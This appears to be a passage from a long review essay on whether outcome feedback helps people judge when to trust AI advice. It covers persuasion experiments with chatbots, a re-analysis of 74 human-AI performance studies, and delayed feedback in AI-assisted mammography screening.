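A made-up example shows how feedback can both help and hurt. Suppose a person answers 70% of two-option questions correctly, a chatbot answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions they disagree on 320, and the chatbot is right on 285 of those. Suppose also that feedback on the chatbot's good record makes the person accept its answer more often when they disagree. The increase is 29 percentage points, the difference between 67% and 38% in Experiment 3, and is the same whether the chatbot is right or wrong. The person then gains about 83 right answers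 and loses about 10. The feedback helps overall unless accepting a wrong answer does more than eight times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, which is sometimes the case in medicine or law.

Feedback may have a better effect when people see the chatbot both succeed and fail. In the third study in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 450 people recruited online solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some problems and wrong on others. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. The other group received neither the bonuses nor the feedback. The table covers the problems on which people consulted the chatbot:

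| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 88% | 92% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20% | 42% |
| Sum of the two rates | 108% | 135% |

The higher sum means that people with feedback and a bonus were much better at telling good advice from bad, but they may not have learned when the chatbot errs. They were also right more often on a problem that everyone attempted without the chatbot, 64% compared with 42%, so they may have thought harder and caught errors by working out the answers themselves. Because Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with a bonus, their study can't separate the two effects.

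### Doubting the argument but not the adviser

Even without feedback, participants could distinguish true advice from false to some extent. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, before the adviser had any record, it persuaded 88% of the people it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 54% when it argued for the wrong one. Over the first four conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, the figures were 81% and 48%. With bare hints, people followed false advice slightly more often than true advice (32% versus 25%), so they seem to have reacted to the quality of the arguments rather than to how plausible the answers were.

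In both experiments, people's answers to the fifth question showed no sign that hearing repeated bad arguments had made them doubt the adviser. In Experiment 2, they said afterwards that the unhelpful adviser had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. People may need someone else to confirm that the adviser was wrong before they draw that conclusion.

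This sensitivity to truth is also weakest when people are unsure of the answer, as they often are when they ask a chatbot for help. Pooling all four experiments, the researchers estimated that true arguments were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when people were 90% confident in their first answer, but only about 1 point more when they were 50% confident.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found further signs that people grow wary of a persuasive chatbot. People took a ten-question quiz for money while chatting with either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right or the wrong answer at random. The share who went along with Claude fell by about 1 percentage point per question, mainly because people increasingly resisted its wrong answers. After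 people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such difference with human persuaders.

This analysis was exploratory, and people who resist once may be harder to persuade in general. But the quiz takers also had more knowledge to judge by than the students in Jones's first two experiments. People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time, while the students did no better than chance before they got advice. Someone who knows a subject fairly well can use that knowledge as a rough substitute for feedback.

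### Human advisers, and whether trust grows

Experiment 4 compared advice from a chatbot, GPT-5, with advice from another participant. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all 263 who received advice also got feedback. The adviser had been right on either all or half of the first four questions, and the final advice was correct half of the time.

GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that many of them could not explain even a right answer convincingly, so a good record may have looked like luck. When defending a true answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

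Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it rather than gain it. In the first conversation, GPT-5 already persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, and the rise to 90% after a perfect record was not statistically significant. However, the first conversations contained a larger share of true advice than the final ones. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, the figure rose from 74% to 90%, which was barely significant.

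Trust also has little room to rise when a chatbot already persuades most people. It had more room in Experiment 3, because people felt sure of their final answer, and those who got feedback on the adviser's perfect record followed it much more often than those who got none. The claim that trust is "lost rather than gained" therefore seems too strong. Without feedback, people trust a chatbot quite a lot, and feedback can raise or lower that trust.

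### How far the results apply

Jones and colleagues balanced the first four questions so that participants could not judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. They note that this may be why their participants did not learn without feedback, whereas people in some studies of human advisers did. If people are right 70% of the time, an adviser that is always right will agree with them on about three questions out of four, and an adviser that is always wrong will agree on about one. That difference would be a useful clue even after four conversations. But on these 30 questions people were right about half the time, so they could have learned almost nothing from agreement even without the balancing. The results without feedback therefore apply best to subjects that users know little about.

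The unhelpful adviser in Experiment 3 is also unlike an ordinary chatbot, because it is wrong on all four questions and argues as persuasively as it can. Everyday chatbot errors are rarer and usually accidental. The helpful adviser, which is right at first and then suddenly wrong, is closer to what users encounter. GPT-4.5 abandoned its assigned answer in 8% of the conversations in Experiment 3, mostly on the final question, so a model that followed its instructions more consistently would probably have persuaded more people.

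The students earned nothing for correct answers, and they might have been more attentive with more at stake. Payment alone may not help much, though. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had access to wrong AI advice were right 9% of the time without payment and 16% with it, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. People without AI were right 27% of the time.

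Five short conversations in one session are also far fewer than people have over months of regular use. Long experience could give people more chances to notice when a chatbot contradicts itself or something they know well. It could also make trusting the chatbot a habit. The experiments were too short to test either possibility. Experiment 4, which tested older participants online, had no group without feedback.

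### Why chatbot users seldom learn the answer

Jones and colleagues believe that prompt, clear feedback like theirs is probably the exception in everyday use. People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, which makes errors hard to notice. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations.

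Even when the outcome becomes known, it may come too late to learn from, as with advice about investments, diet or careers. The outcome may also have many causes. If an applicant doesn't get a job, the chatbot's advice on the cover letter may have been bad, or another candidate may have been better. As in the speed-dating forecasts, one such outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Some questions, such as ones about history, politics or what a friend meant by a remark, may never get a definite answer.

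Some uses are easier to check. A programmer can often run the code and see at once whether it works, but Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small share of use. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email can judge the tone by reading it, but may not be able to tell whether a fact the chatbot added is true. Jones and colleagues compared only full, authoritative feedback with no feedback, and call for research on the weaker and less reliable signals in between.

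Users can also create their own feedback by looking up the answer elsewhere, but they will tend to check the answers that look doubtful. The errors they find are therefore a biased sample that underrepresents convincing errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking altogether if AI is right often enough. A user who stops checking saves time when the answers are right, but loses the feedback that would show when the chatbot has become less reliable or is answering a kind of question it handles badly.

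## A re-analysis of 74 studies of human-AI performance

Ahn and Jones each measured the effect of feedback within their own experiments. Another approach is to collect many experiments and check whether people and AI did better together in the ones that gave feedback. The data come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers describe 106 experiments and provide 370 comparisons, because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

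### A common unit

Some experiments count correct answers, while others measure the error in a price estimate or the time a task takes. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (average with AI − baseline average) / standard deviation

*J* is a correction for small samples, approximately 1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of participants. Suppose 20 people working with an AI get 72% right on average, the baseline group of 20 gets 75%, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference divided by the standard deviation is −3 / 10 = −0.30, *J* is 0.98, and *g* is −0.29. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

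Vaccaro and colleagues measured augmentation against the human alone, and synergy (also called complementarity) against the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

The same gap in accuracy can produce very different values of *g*, because people's scores vary more by chance when an experiment has few trials. If everyone had a true accuracy of 75%, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points over 15 trials but only 3 points over 240. A loss of 3 points would then give a *g* of about −0.3 in the short experiment and −1.1 in the long one. Real participants also differ in skill, so the two values are usually closer than this, but a large *g* does not always mean a large practical difference.

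### Better than people, worse than the best

On average, people did better with an AI than without one, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone:

| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
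| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI gave explanations | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| AI gave no explanations | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

The largest contrast is between tasks where people were better than the AI and tasks where they were worse. One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, used the same procedure for a task of each kind. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Settling disagreements at random would produce a score between the two solo scores, so participants must have been able to tell good advice from bad on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at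 a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The overall pattern persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI. Augmentation averaged 0.53. Synergy averaged −0.35 across the 171 comparisons that included the AI's score when working alone. They don't report whether synergy differed between studies with and without outcome feedback.

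### Few studies gave feedback

Berger and colleagues re-examined the original 74 studies and recorded, for each of the 370 conditions, whether participants had a chance to learn. Two coders examined each condition independently. In the median condition, participants completed 30 trials, and in 332 of the 370 there was only one session. More than half of the conditions had no practice trials. All 370 took place in a laboratory or online rather than during routine work.

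Only 10 of the 74 studies (14%) gave outcome feedback during the main task. These studies account for 98 of the 370 conditions (26%), and 94 of those conditions gave feedback after every trial. No study varied whether participants received outcome feedback.

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed an overlapping literature, mostly from 2018 to 2021. According to Berger and colleagues, 6 of its 124 studies (5%) gave outcome feedback. That is probably an undercount, because Lai and colleagues list six papers that explored the effects of feedback, not every paper that provided it. For instance, their list omits Dietvorst's airline-passenger task, which the survey covers and in which some participants saw the model's forecasts with the true results. Still, both reviews suggest that feedback is rare in this research. Lai and colleagues also criticise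 the field's focus on isolated decisions and call for studies that follow people over time in real settings.

### Estimates with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. They used a Bayesian method that averages over many statistical models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The table shows the estimates from the first version of their paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, and its supplement. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals. If the models are right, each interval has a 95% probability of including the true value.

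| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Only the interval for explanations without feedback clearly excludes zero. The interval for all studies without feedback just reaches zero, and zero lies well inside the other four. The best-supported result is therefore that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the AI gave explanations but people got no outcome feedback. The evidence that they do better together than either does alone when people get feedback is much weaker, even when the AI gives explanations.

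The estimated difference between studies with and without feedback is 0.34 across all studies (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 for those with explanations (0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a model in which feedback matters than one in which it does not. Based on these, someone who began with even odds should end up about 70% sure that feedback matters across all studies, 95% sure for studies with explanations and 37% sure for those without.

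A plausible reason for the contrast is that people can learn from explanations when they also see outcomes. If an explanation shows that an AI based its verdict on the background of a photograph, a person who sees outcomes can discover that such verdicts are often wrong. Without outcomes, the explanation may make the verdict more convincing. But Ahn's speed-dating experiment, which randomly assigned both feedback and explanations, found no extra benefit from combining them.

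These estimates are not directly comparable with the average of −0.23 that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Both −0.17 and 0.12 are higher than −0.23, which would be impossible if the overall figure were a weighted average of the two. The change of method probably explains this, since the Bayesian models allow for publication bias and tend to pull uncertain estimates towards zero.

The supplement and the main text give the same estimates for studies with explanations but different study counts. The main text refers to 10 studies with feedback and 14 tasks, while the supplement lists 11 publications and 13 tasks. The listed publications account for 137 comparisons, but the coding table has only 98 conditions with feedback, possibly because some of the publications also included conditions without it. Feedback was rare by any of these counts, but with so few studies, adding or removing one could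 shift the estimates.

The August 2026 revision has a more cautious title, which calls human learning "an understudied but promising lever" for synergy rather than "crucial", as in the first version. The new wording suits the evidence better because the estimates are uncertain and the comparison does not show that feedback caused the difference.

### Other possible causes

The first version's models use only one study characteristic, the presence of feedback, to explain differences in synergy. Berger and colleagues also ran separate models for studies with and without explanations, and they accounted for publication bias and for the fact that results from the same experiment tend to be similar. These steps don't rule out that studies with feedback differed in other ways that made synergy easier.

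The difference between studies that could most obviously explain the gap is the relative skill of people and AI. Average synergy was 0.46 when people were better alone and −0.54 when the AI was, a difference of 1. Suppose feedback has no effect, but people were better than the AI in 54% of the comparisons with feedback and 25% of those without. Average synergy would then be about 0.29 higher with feedback, which matches the observed gap between 0.12 and −0.17. An imbalance of that size is possible when only 10 or 11 studies gave feedback. Among studies with explanations, the gap was about 0.6, so relative skill alone would explain it only if the imbalance were about 60 percentage points. That is less likely, but a smaller imbalance would be enough if other differences also contributed.

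The type of task may be one of those differences. Vaccaro and colleagues found average synergy of 0.07 for tasks with images and −0.17 for tasks with text. At least 55% of the comparisons from publications on the supplement's feedback list used image tasks, compared with 44% of comparisons in the whole collection. Tejeda's noisy-image experiments alone provide 48 of the list's 137 comparisons, and their participants had other advantages besides feedback.

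The result for explanations combined with feedback depends on even fewer sources. The supplement lists five publications that used both, and one, by Bansal and colleagues, contributed 36 of the 65 comparisons. That publication covers beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions. On the law-school questions, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which makes complementarity easier to achieve than when one partner is far better than the other.

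Data on individual trials could help separate learning from differences in tasks, because an effect of learning should grow over the session. Learning would be the more convincing explanation if people with feedback started no better than those without it but did better later. But only three of the studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed across trials. They involved labelling images, sorting recyclables and classifying pictures of shapes. The other studies with feedback and the data from Vaccaro and colleagues give only averages over the session, so the re-analysis could not test for learning over time.

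Even a rise over trials would need careful interpretation, because feedback can teach people the task as well as when to trust the AI. A person who gets better at recognising leaves will score higher both alone and with the AI, and the measure of synergy may not change. To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers would need to compare people who get feedback while working alone, people who get the same feedback while working with the AI, and people who get no feedback.

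### Do experiments overstate or understate performance?

Berger and colleagues conclude that most of the literature understates what people and AI could achieve. The same pattern also supports the opposite complaint, that experiments with feedback overstate performance in workplaces without it. Both can be true, because they concern different kinds of experiment and different questions about the workplace:

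| | To predict work without outcomes | To predict work with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment without feedback | Conditions match | Understates performance |
| Experiment with feedback | Overstates performance | Conditions match |

Suppose feedback does raise synergy from −0.17 to 0.12. A bank whose loan officers never see outcomes would overestimate its synergy by 0.29 if it relied on experiments with feedback. A bank deciding whether to start collecting outcomes and showing them to staff would underestimate the synergy it could reach, by the same amount, if it relied on experiments without feedback. If feedback has no effect, neither error would occur.

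Understatement could affect the literature as a whole more than overstatement could. Overstatement is possible only in the 98 conditions with feedback. If each of them were too high by 0.29 as a guide to work without outcomes, a simple average over all 370 conditions would be too high by about 0.08. Understatement could affect the other 272, and adding 0.29 to each would raise the average by about 0.21, from −0.23 to roughly zero. This calculation is rough because the meta-analysis does not weight all conditions equally. But it suggests that even if the estimated effect is causal, giving everyone feedback would remove most of the average loss without producing much complementarity. Better feedback, or more trials to learn from it, might do more.

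Overstatement also cannot explain complementarity in experiments that gave no feedback. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of the 315 comparisons in the collection had a positive *g* for synergy. At most 98 of those could have come from conditions with feedback, so at least 42 came from conditions without it. Some of these positive results may be due to chance, but others are large. The bird experiment, in which people and AI scored 90% together, is not on the supplement's list of studies with feedback. Some of its participants did read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, so they learned about the error boundary from the researchers rather than from outcomes.

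In other studies, people and AI did better together than either did alone by dividing the work, so that people had less need to judge the AI's answers. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed the rest to a human. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the human alone and 75% for the AI alone. Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists correct the features that an AI used to assess stroke patients, which raised accuracy to 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. Neither study is on the feedback list. A lack of feedback is also not the only reason people and AI fail to do better together, since Tejeda's participants had feedback on every trial and still did not outperform the two stronger classifiers.

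The re-analysis cannot show how large either error is in practice, because none of the 370 conditions took place in a real workplace. Professionals may already know a lot about their cases, or they may have less time and attention for each one than experiment participants do. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the set-ups researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

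### What participants need to know

A low score can also mean that the researchers withheld information the participants needed. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers often call decisions flawed without having given people enough information to identify the best one (*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, 2024, which appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*). Their test is whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from what the experiment provided. That person would need to know the possible outcomes, the available choices, how the researchers score each choice, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome.

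One example in the re-analysis is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants know that it is right 80% of the time. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is delayed or pass up one that is on time. They also see a confidence score, but nobody tells them how common delays are or which flights were delayed.

A simplified version without the confidence score shows why this matters. Assume that the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time, and people should not book. If only 10% are delayed, the chance that a predicted delay is correct is

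(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%,

and people should book in spite of the warning. Someone who heeds every warning is making the best choice in one case and relying on the AI too much in the other, but has no way of knowing which case applies.

Feedback would help here because, after 20 flights, a participant would have seen about two delays in one case and ten in the other, which is usually enough to tell them apart. But the researchers could also tell participants how common delays are. Hullman and colleagues note that experiments that rely on feedback alone tend to need many trials. Feedback can also confuse participants if the AI's accuracy in the experiment differs from the figure in the instructions.

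To see how common the problem is, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies from Lai's survey. Their test applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. Four others did not report enough detail to judge.

Berger and colleagues cite this argument to support their view that the literature is too pessimistic, but the argument is about how to interpret scores. A finding that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone remains true whatever the participants knew. It doesn't show that the participants reasoned badly, or that better-informed people would do equally poorly. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's performance with the best that anyone could achieve with the same information.

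In the 100-case example, someone who knows only the AI's overall accuracy can score at most 80, so a person who scores 78 has made almost full use of what they know. Someone who knows the error boundary can score up to 94. A researcher who compared the 78 with the 94 would be blaming the first person for not using information they didn't have.

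## Late and disputed answers in medical imaging, and an experiment on delay

In the 74 re-analysed studies, the researchers had a ground truth and could have shown it to participants. When a doctor reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, nobody yet knows whether the woman has cancer, and for most women no definite answer ever comes. But breast screening programmes record when errors are discovered, so it is possible to work out how much a doctor could learn from them.

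### From the mammogram to the answer

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI sorted each screening mammogram for reading by one radiologist or two. It also highlighted suspicious findings, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. England has detailed public rules for what happens after a mammogram is read. Its screening programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71.

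Suppose a programme with England's rules used AI as the Swedish trial did. A reader looks at the mammogram and the AI's marks and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If two readers disagree, a third reader or a group discussion settles it. A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. A woman who is not recalled gets a normal result. If doctors diagnose breast cancer before her next scheduled screening, it counts as an interval cancer.

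The table shows what happens to each kind of error under two sets of English guidance: *Breast screening* (2024), which covers interval cancers, and *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024).

| Error | When it comes to light | Does the person responsible find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a woman who has no cancer | After the clinic's tests | Yes, if they look up the results or attend the meeting on the case |
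| Missing a cancer that the other reader catches | After the clinic's tests | At least as a rate, at their annual appraisal |
| Clearing a woman at the clinic who has cancer | At an interval diagnosis or the next screening | Yes, the service should tell them what its review found |
| Missing a cancer that causes symptoms before the next screening | Up to three years later | Perhaps, through reviews of interval cancers |
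| Missing a cancer that the next screening finds | About three years later | Not under these rules |

Readers are expected to take part in reviews of interval cancers, but the rules do not require anyone to inform the particular readers who judged the mammogram normal. Some services may do so anyway. The woman can ask for the result of the review and should get it within four months of the screening service learning of her cancer.

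Readers therefore get prompt answers almost only about women who are recalled. If the AI marks an area and the reader dismisses it, no test follows, and the reader doesn't find out whether that was right unless a cancer appears later. Using AI to send some mammograms to a single reader also removes a source of feedback, because no second reader can catch a miss.

### One reader's year

Mammogram readers in England must read at least 5,000 cases a year, and the typical radiologist reads about 5,500. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), an analysis of 6.1 million women's mammograms from 2014 to 2017, found that a reader with 5,000 cases a year recommends recall in 5.3% of them, and that 14.4% of the women recommended for recall turn out to have cancer. The study's fitted trend implies that, per 1,000 cases, the other reader of the same mammograms catches about 0.8 cancers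 that this reader missed.

Interval cancers occur in about 3 of every 1,000 women screened. On review, 80% of them were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% were so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% were ones that most readers would have caught. For 5,000 cases, these rates give:

| What happened | Cases a year | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended recall, no cancer found | 227 | Soon |
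| Recommended recall, cancer found | 38 | Soon |
| Missed a cancer that the other reader caught | 4 | Soon |
| Interval cancer that most readers would have caught | 1 | Up to three years later |
| Interval cancer with only subtle signs | 2 | Up to three years later |
| Interval cancer with nothing visible | 12 | Up to three years later |

These are rough averages. The 227 include some women who did not have to visit the clinic because of the other reader or a group discussion, and the reader may have wanted to recall some of the women with interval cancers but been overruled. Still, a reader could learn of about three visible interval cancers a year, only one of them a clear miss. If interval cancers are spread evenly over the three years, the average wait is 18 months, during which the reader reads another 7,500 cases.

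Participants in the dot task saw the AI make about 25 errors in nine minutes. A reader who sees three visible interval cancers a year would need about eight years to see 25, and the supplier would probably have changed the AI by then. The AI would also have missed some of those cancers, so not every case would show the reader when to believe a mark they had dismissed.

The answers that arrive quickly are mostly about false alarms, which could teach readers to recall fewer women without teaching them to find more cancers. The English data fit that pattern. Readers with 2,000 cases a year recalled 5.8% of women and those with 15,000 recalled 3.8%, but both groups found cancers at about the same rate. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* notes that the causation may be reversed, with better readers taking on more work. Busier readers also missed fewer cancers that a colleague then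 caught, though the way services pair readers and settle disagreements could have distorted that figure. The study has no data on interval cancers by reader because the national database did not link the two.

### How long a trial has to wait

Researchers face the same delay when they test an AI. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. In January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

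Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. This showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance, but the difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

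The sensitivity figures depend on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. They imply that screening found nearly 80 more cancers with AI than without (about 340 versus 260), yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have gone undetected until a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. If more cancers turn up in the control group later, standard reading will appear to have missed more than the trial counted.

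The trial shows that AI-supported screening can work well even though radiologists learn of few misses. It compared two ways of screening, not radiologists with and without feedback, so it does not show whether they could have done better if they had learned more about the AI's errors.

### Deciding what counts as a miss

A biopsy can establish that a woman has cancer now, but whether a reader should have seen it on a mammogram from two years ago is a matter of opinion. Under *Breast screening*, at least two reviewers examine the old mammogram independently, before they see the images from the diagnosis. They classify the original reading as "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer was obvious and they all agree that they would have recalled the woman. If they disagree, the reading counts as "satisfactory with learning points".

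The number of official misses therefore depends partly on how many people review each case. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of calling a particular cancer obvious, two reviewers will agree that it was a miss 64% of the time, and all four of a group of four will agree 41% of the time. Screening units have also differed in how they classified these cancers, according to a national survey mentioned in *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020).

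Even a reader who hears about an interval cancer may get an ambiguous answer. "Satisfactory with learning points" could mean that the signs were nearly impossible to see, or that one reviewer would have recalled the woman and another would not.

### Radiologists who judge the AI without outcomes

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed how 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital treated AI advice. The observations took more than 500 hours over ten months in 2019 and covered three departments. The radiologists used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans and breast cancer on mammograms, and to estimate the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. They formed their own opinion first and then opened the AI's result, which came without an explanation and usually differed from theirs.

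Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their conclusions because of the AI. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices and compared the scan with older ones. They accepted some marks and overruled others. One kept returning to the tool because "every now and then it picks up something real".

The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the AI's marks when they disagreed with them. They read over 100 cases a day, at less than three minutes each, and years of apparently useless marks had convinced them that the tool added little. Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether dismissing the marks helped or harmed patients, because they did not have full data on patients' later health. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back about an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. The AI seemed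 to have been right, but confirming this would require knowing the woman's later health.

The breast radiologists would have had much the same experience whether or not the tool was useful. Suppose an AI marks 300 of every 1,000 mammograms. By the English figures, about 11 of the 1,000 women have a cancer that is found at screening or before the next one. At least 289 of the 300 marked women therefore have no known cancer, and a radiologist who dismissed every mark would be right at least 96% of the time. Any cancers among the marked women could be worth finding, but the radiologist would learn of them late or never.

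Lebovitz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between departments, including time pressure and how much the images allow radiologists to investigate. A CT scan has many slices and settings, so a lung radiologist can often check an AI mark by looking again. This partly substitutes for outcome feedback, since it can show that the AI has found a nodule but not that the nodule is cancer.

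The radiologists assessing bone age had little to examine beyond one X-ray and a textbook of standard images. They rarely changed their answers either, though disagreements with the tool made some of them doubt themselves. One wondered whether the problem was the tool or their own ability to read bone ages.

### Other experts as the ground truth

Hospitals that want to know an AI's accuracy before buying it run into the same difficulty. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at the same hospital, most of them practising radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools. The developers had reported high accuracy for all five. The hospital then ran its own pilot studies, with these sources of ground truth:

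| Tool | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a specialist | One senior specialist's outlines |
| Estimating bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Finding urgent chest X-rays | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Two radiologists' consensus |
| Reading mammograms | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
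| Reading breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

For three of the tools, "accuracy" had meant agreement with other experts from the start. The two breast tools were based on better evidence, but the hospital replaced most of it with a radiologist's opinion, adding biopsy results or a three-month follow-up when these were available. One manager objected that it takes at least a year to confirm a false negative in breast cancer.

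All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers had expected. The tools may have been poor, but an imperfect ground truth also makes a good tool look bad. An official evaluation that scores an AI against a radiologist's opinion uses the agreement heuristic. If the radiologist is right 85% of the time on yes/no questions, a perfect AI would score only 85%, and an AI that copied all the radiologist's mistakes would score 100%.

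The developers' labels were also weak because the experts who labelled mammograms for one comparison did not look at the patients' earlier images, though radiologists regard comparison with earlier images as essential in ordinary practice. The experts worked without them so that people and AI would have the same information.

The managers went ahead with the three tools supported only by expert opinion, and were undecided about the two breast tools. They thought current methods for measuring tumours and bone age were so uncertain that even a flawed tool might help. They also thought the chest tool could do little harm, since it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. They knew what good evidence for the breast tools would look like, but their pilots had not produced it.

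The same problem affects outcome feedback. If a hospital told its radiologists after each case whether the AI had been "right", and judged this by a colleague's opinion, they would learn to predict that colleague's opinions. That could be useful where the colleague is much better than they are, but they would also learn the colleague's errors.

### One score for many decisions

When a missed cancer is discovered, the fault may lie with the AI, either reader, or whoever settled a disagreement between them. Working out which earlier decision caused a later result is called credit assignment. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that led to them.

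Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people handle this problem with two AI advisers. They analysed data from 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. The player had five aircraft to defend a ship and attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send to attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. The final score, based on the damage to each ship, appeared at the end.

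A full game could involve 14 choices, seven about defence and seven about attack, but produced only one final score. Suppose each choice adds its own amount to the score, and these amounts vary independently and equally from game to game. The final score then has 14 times the variance of any one choice's contribution, so a player would need about 14 times as many observations to learn as much about that choice from final scores as from seeing its effect directly.

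The games also differed in difficulty. Each hard game except the last came before an easier one, so a player who lost a hard game and changed something would often have done better in the next game whether or not the change helped.

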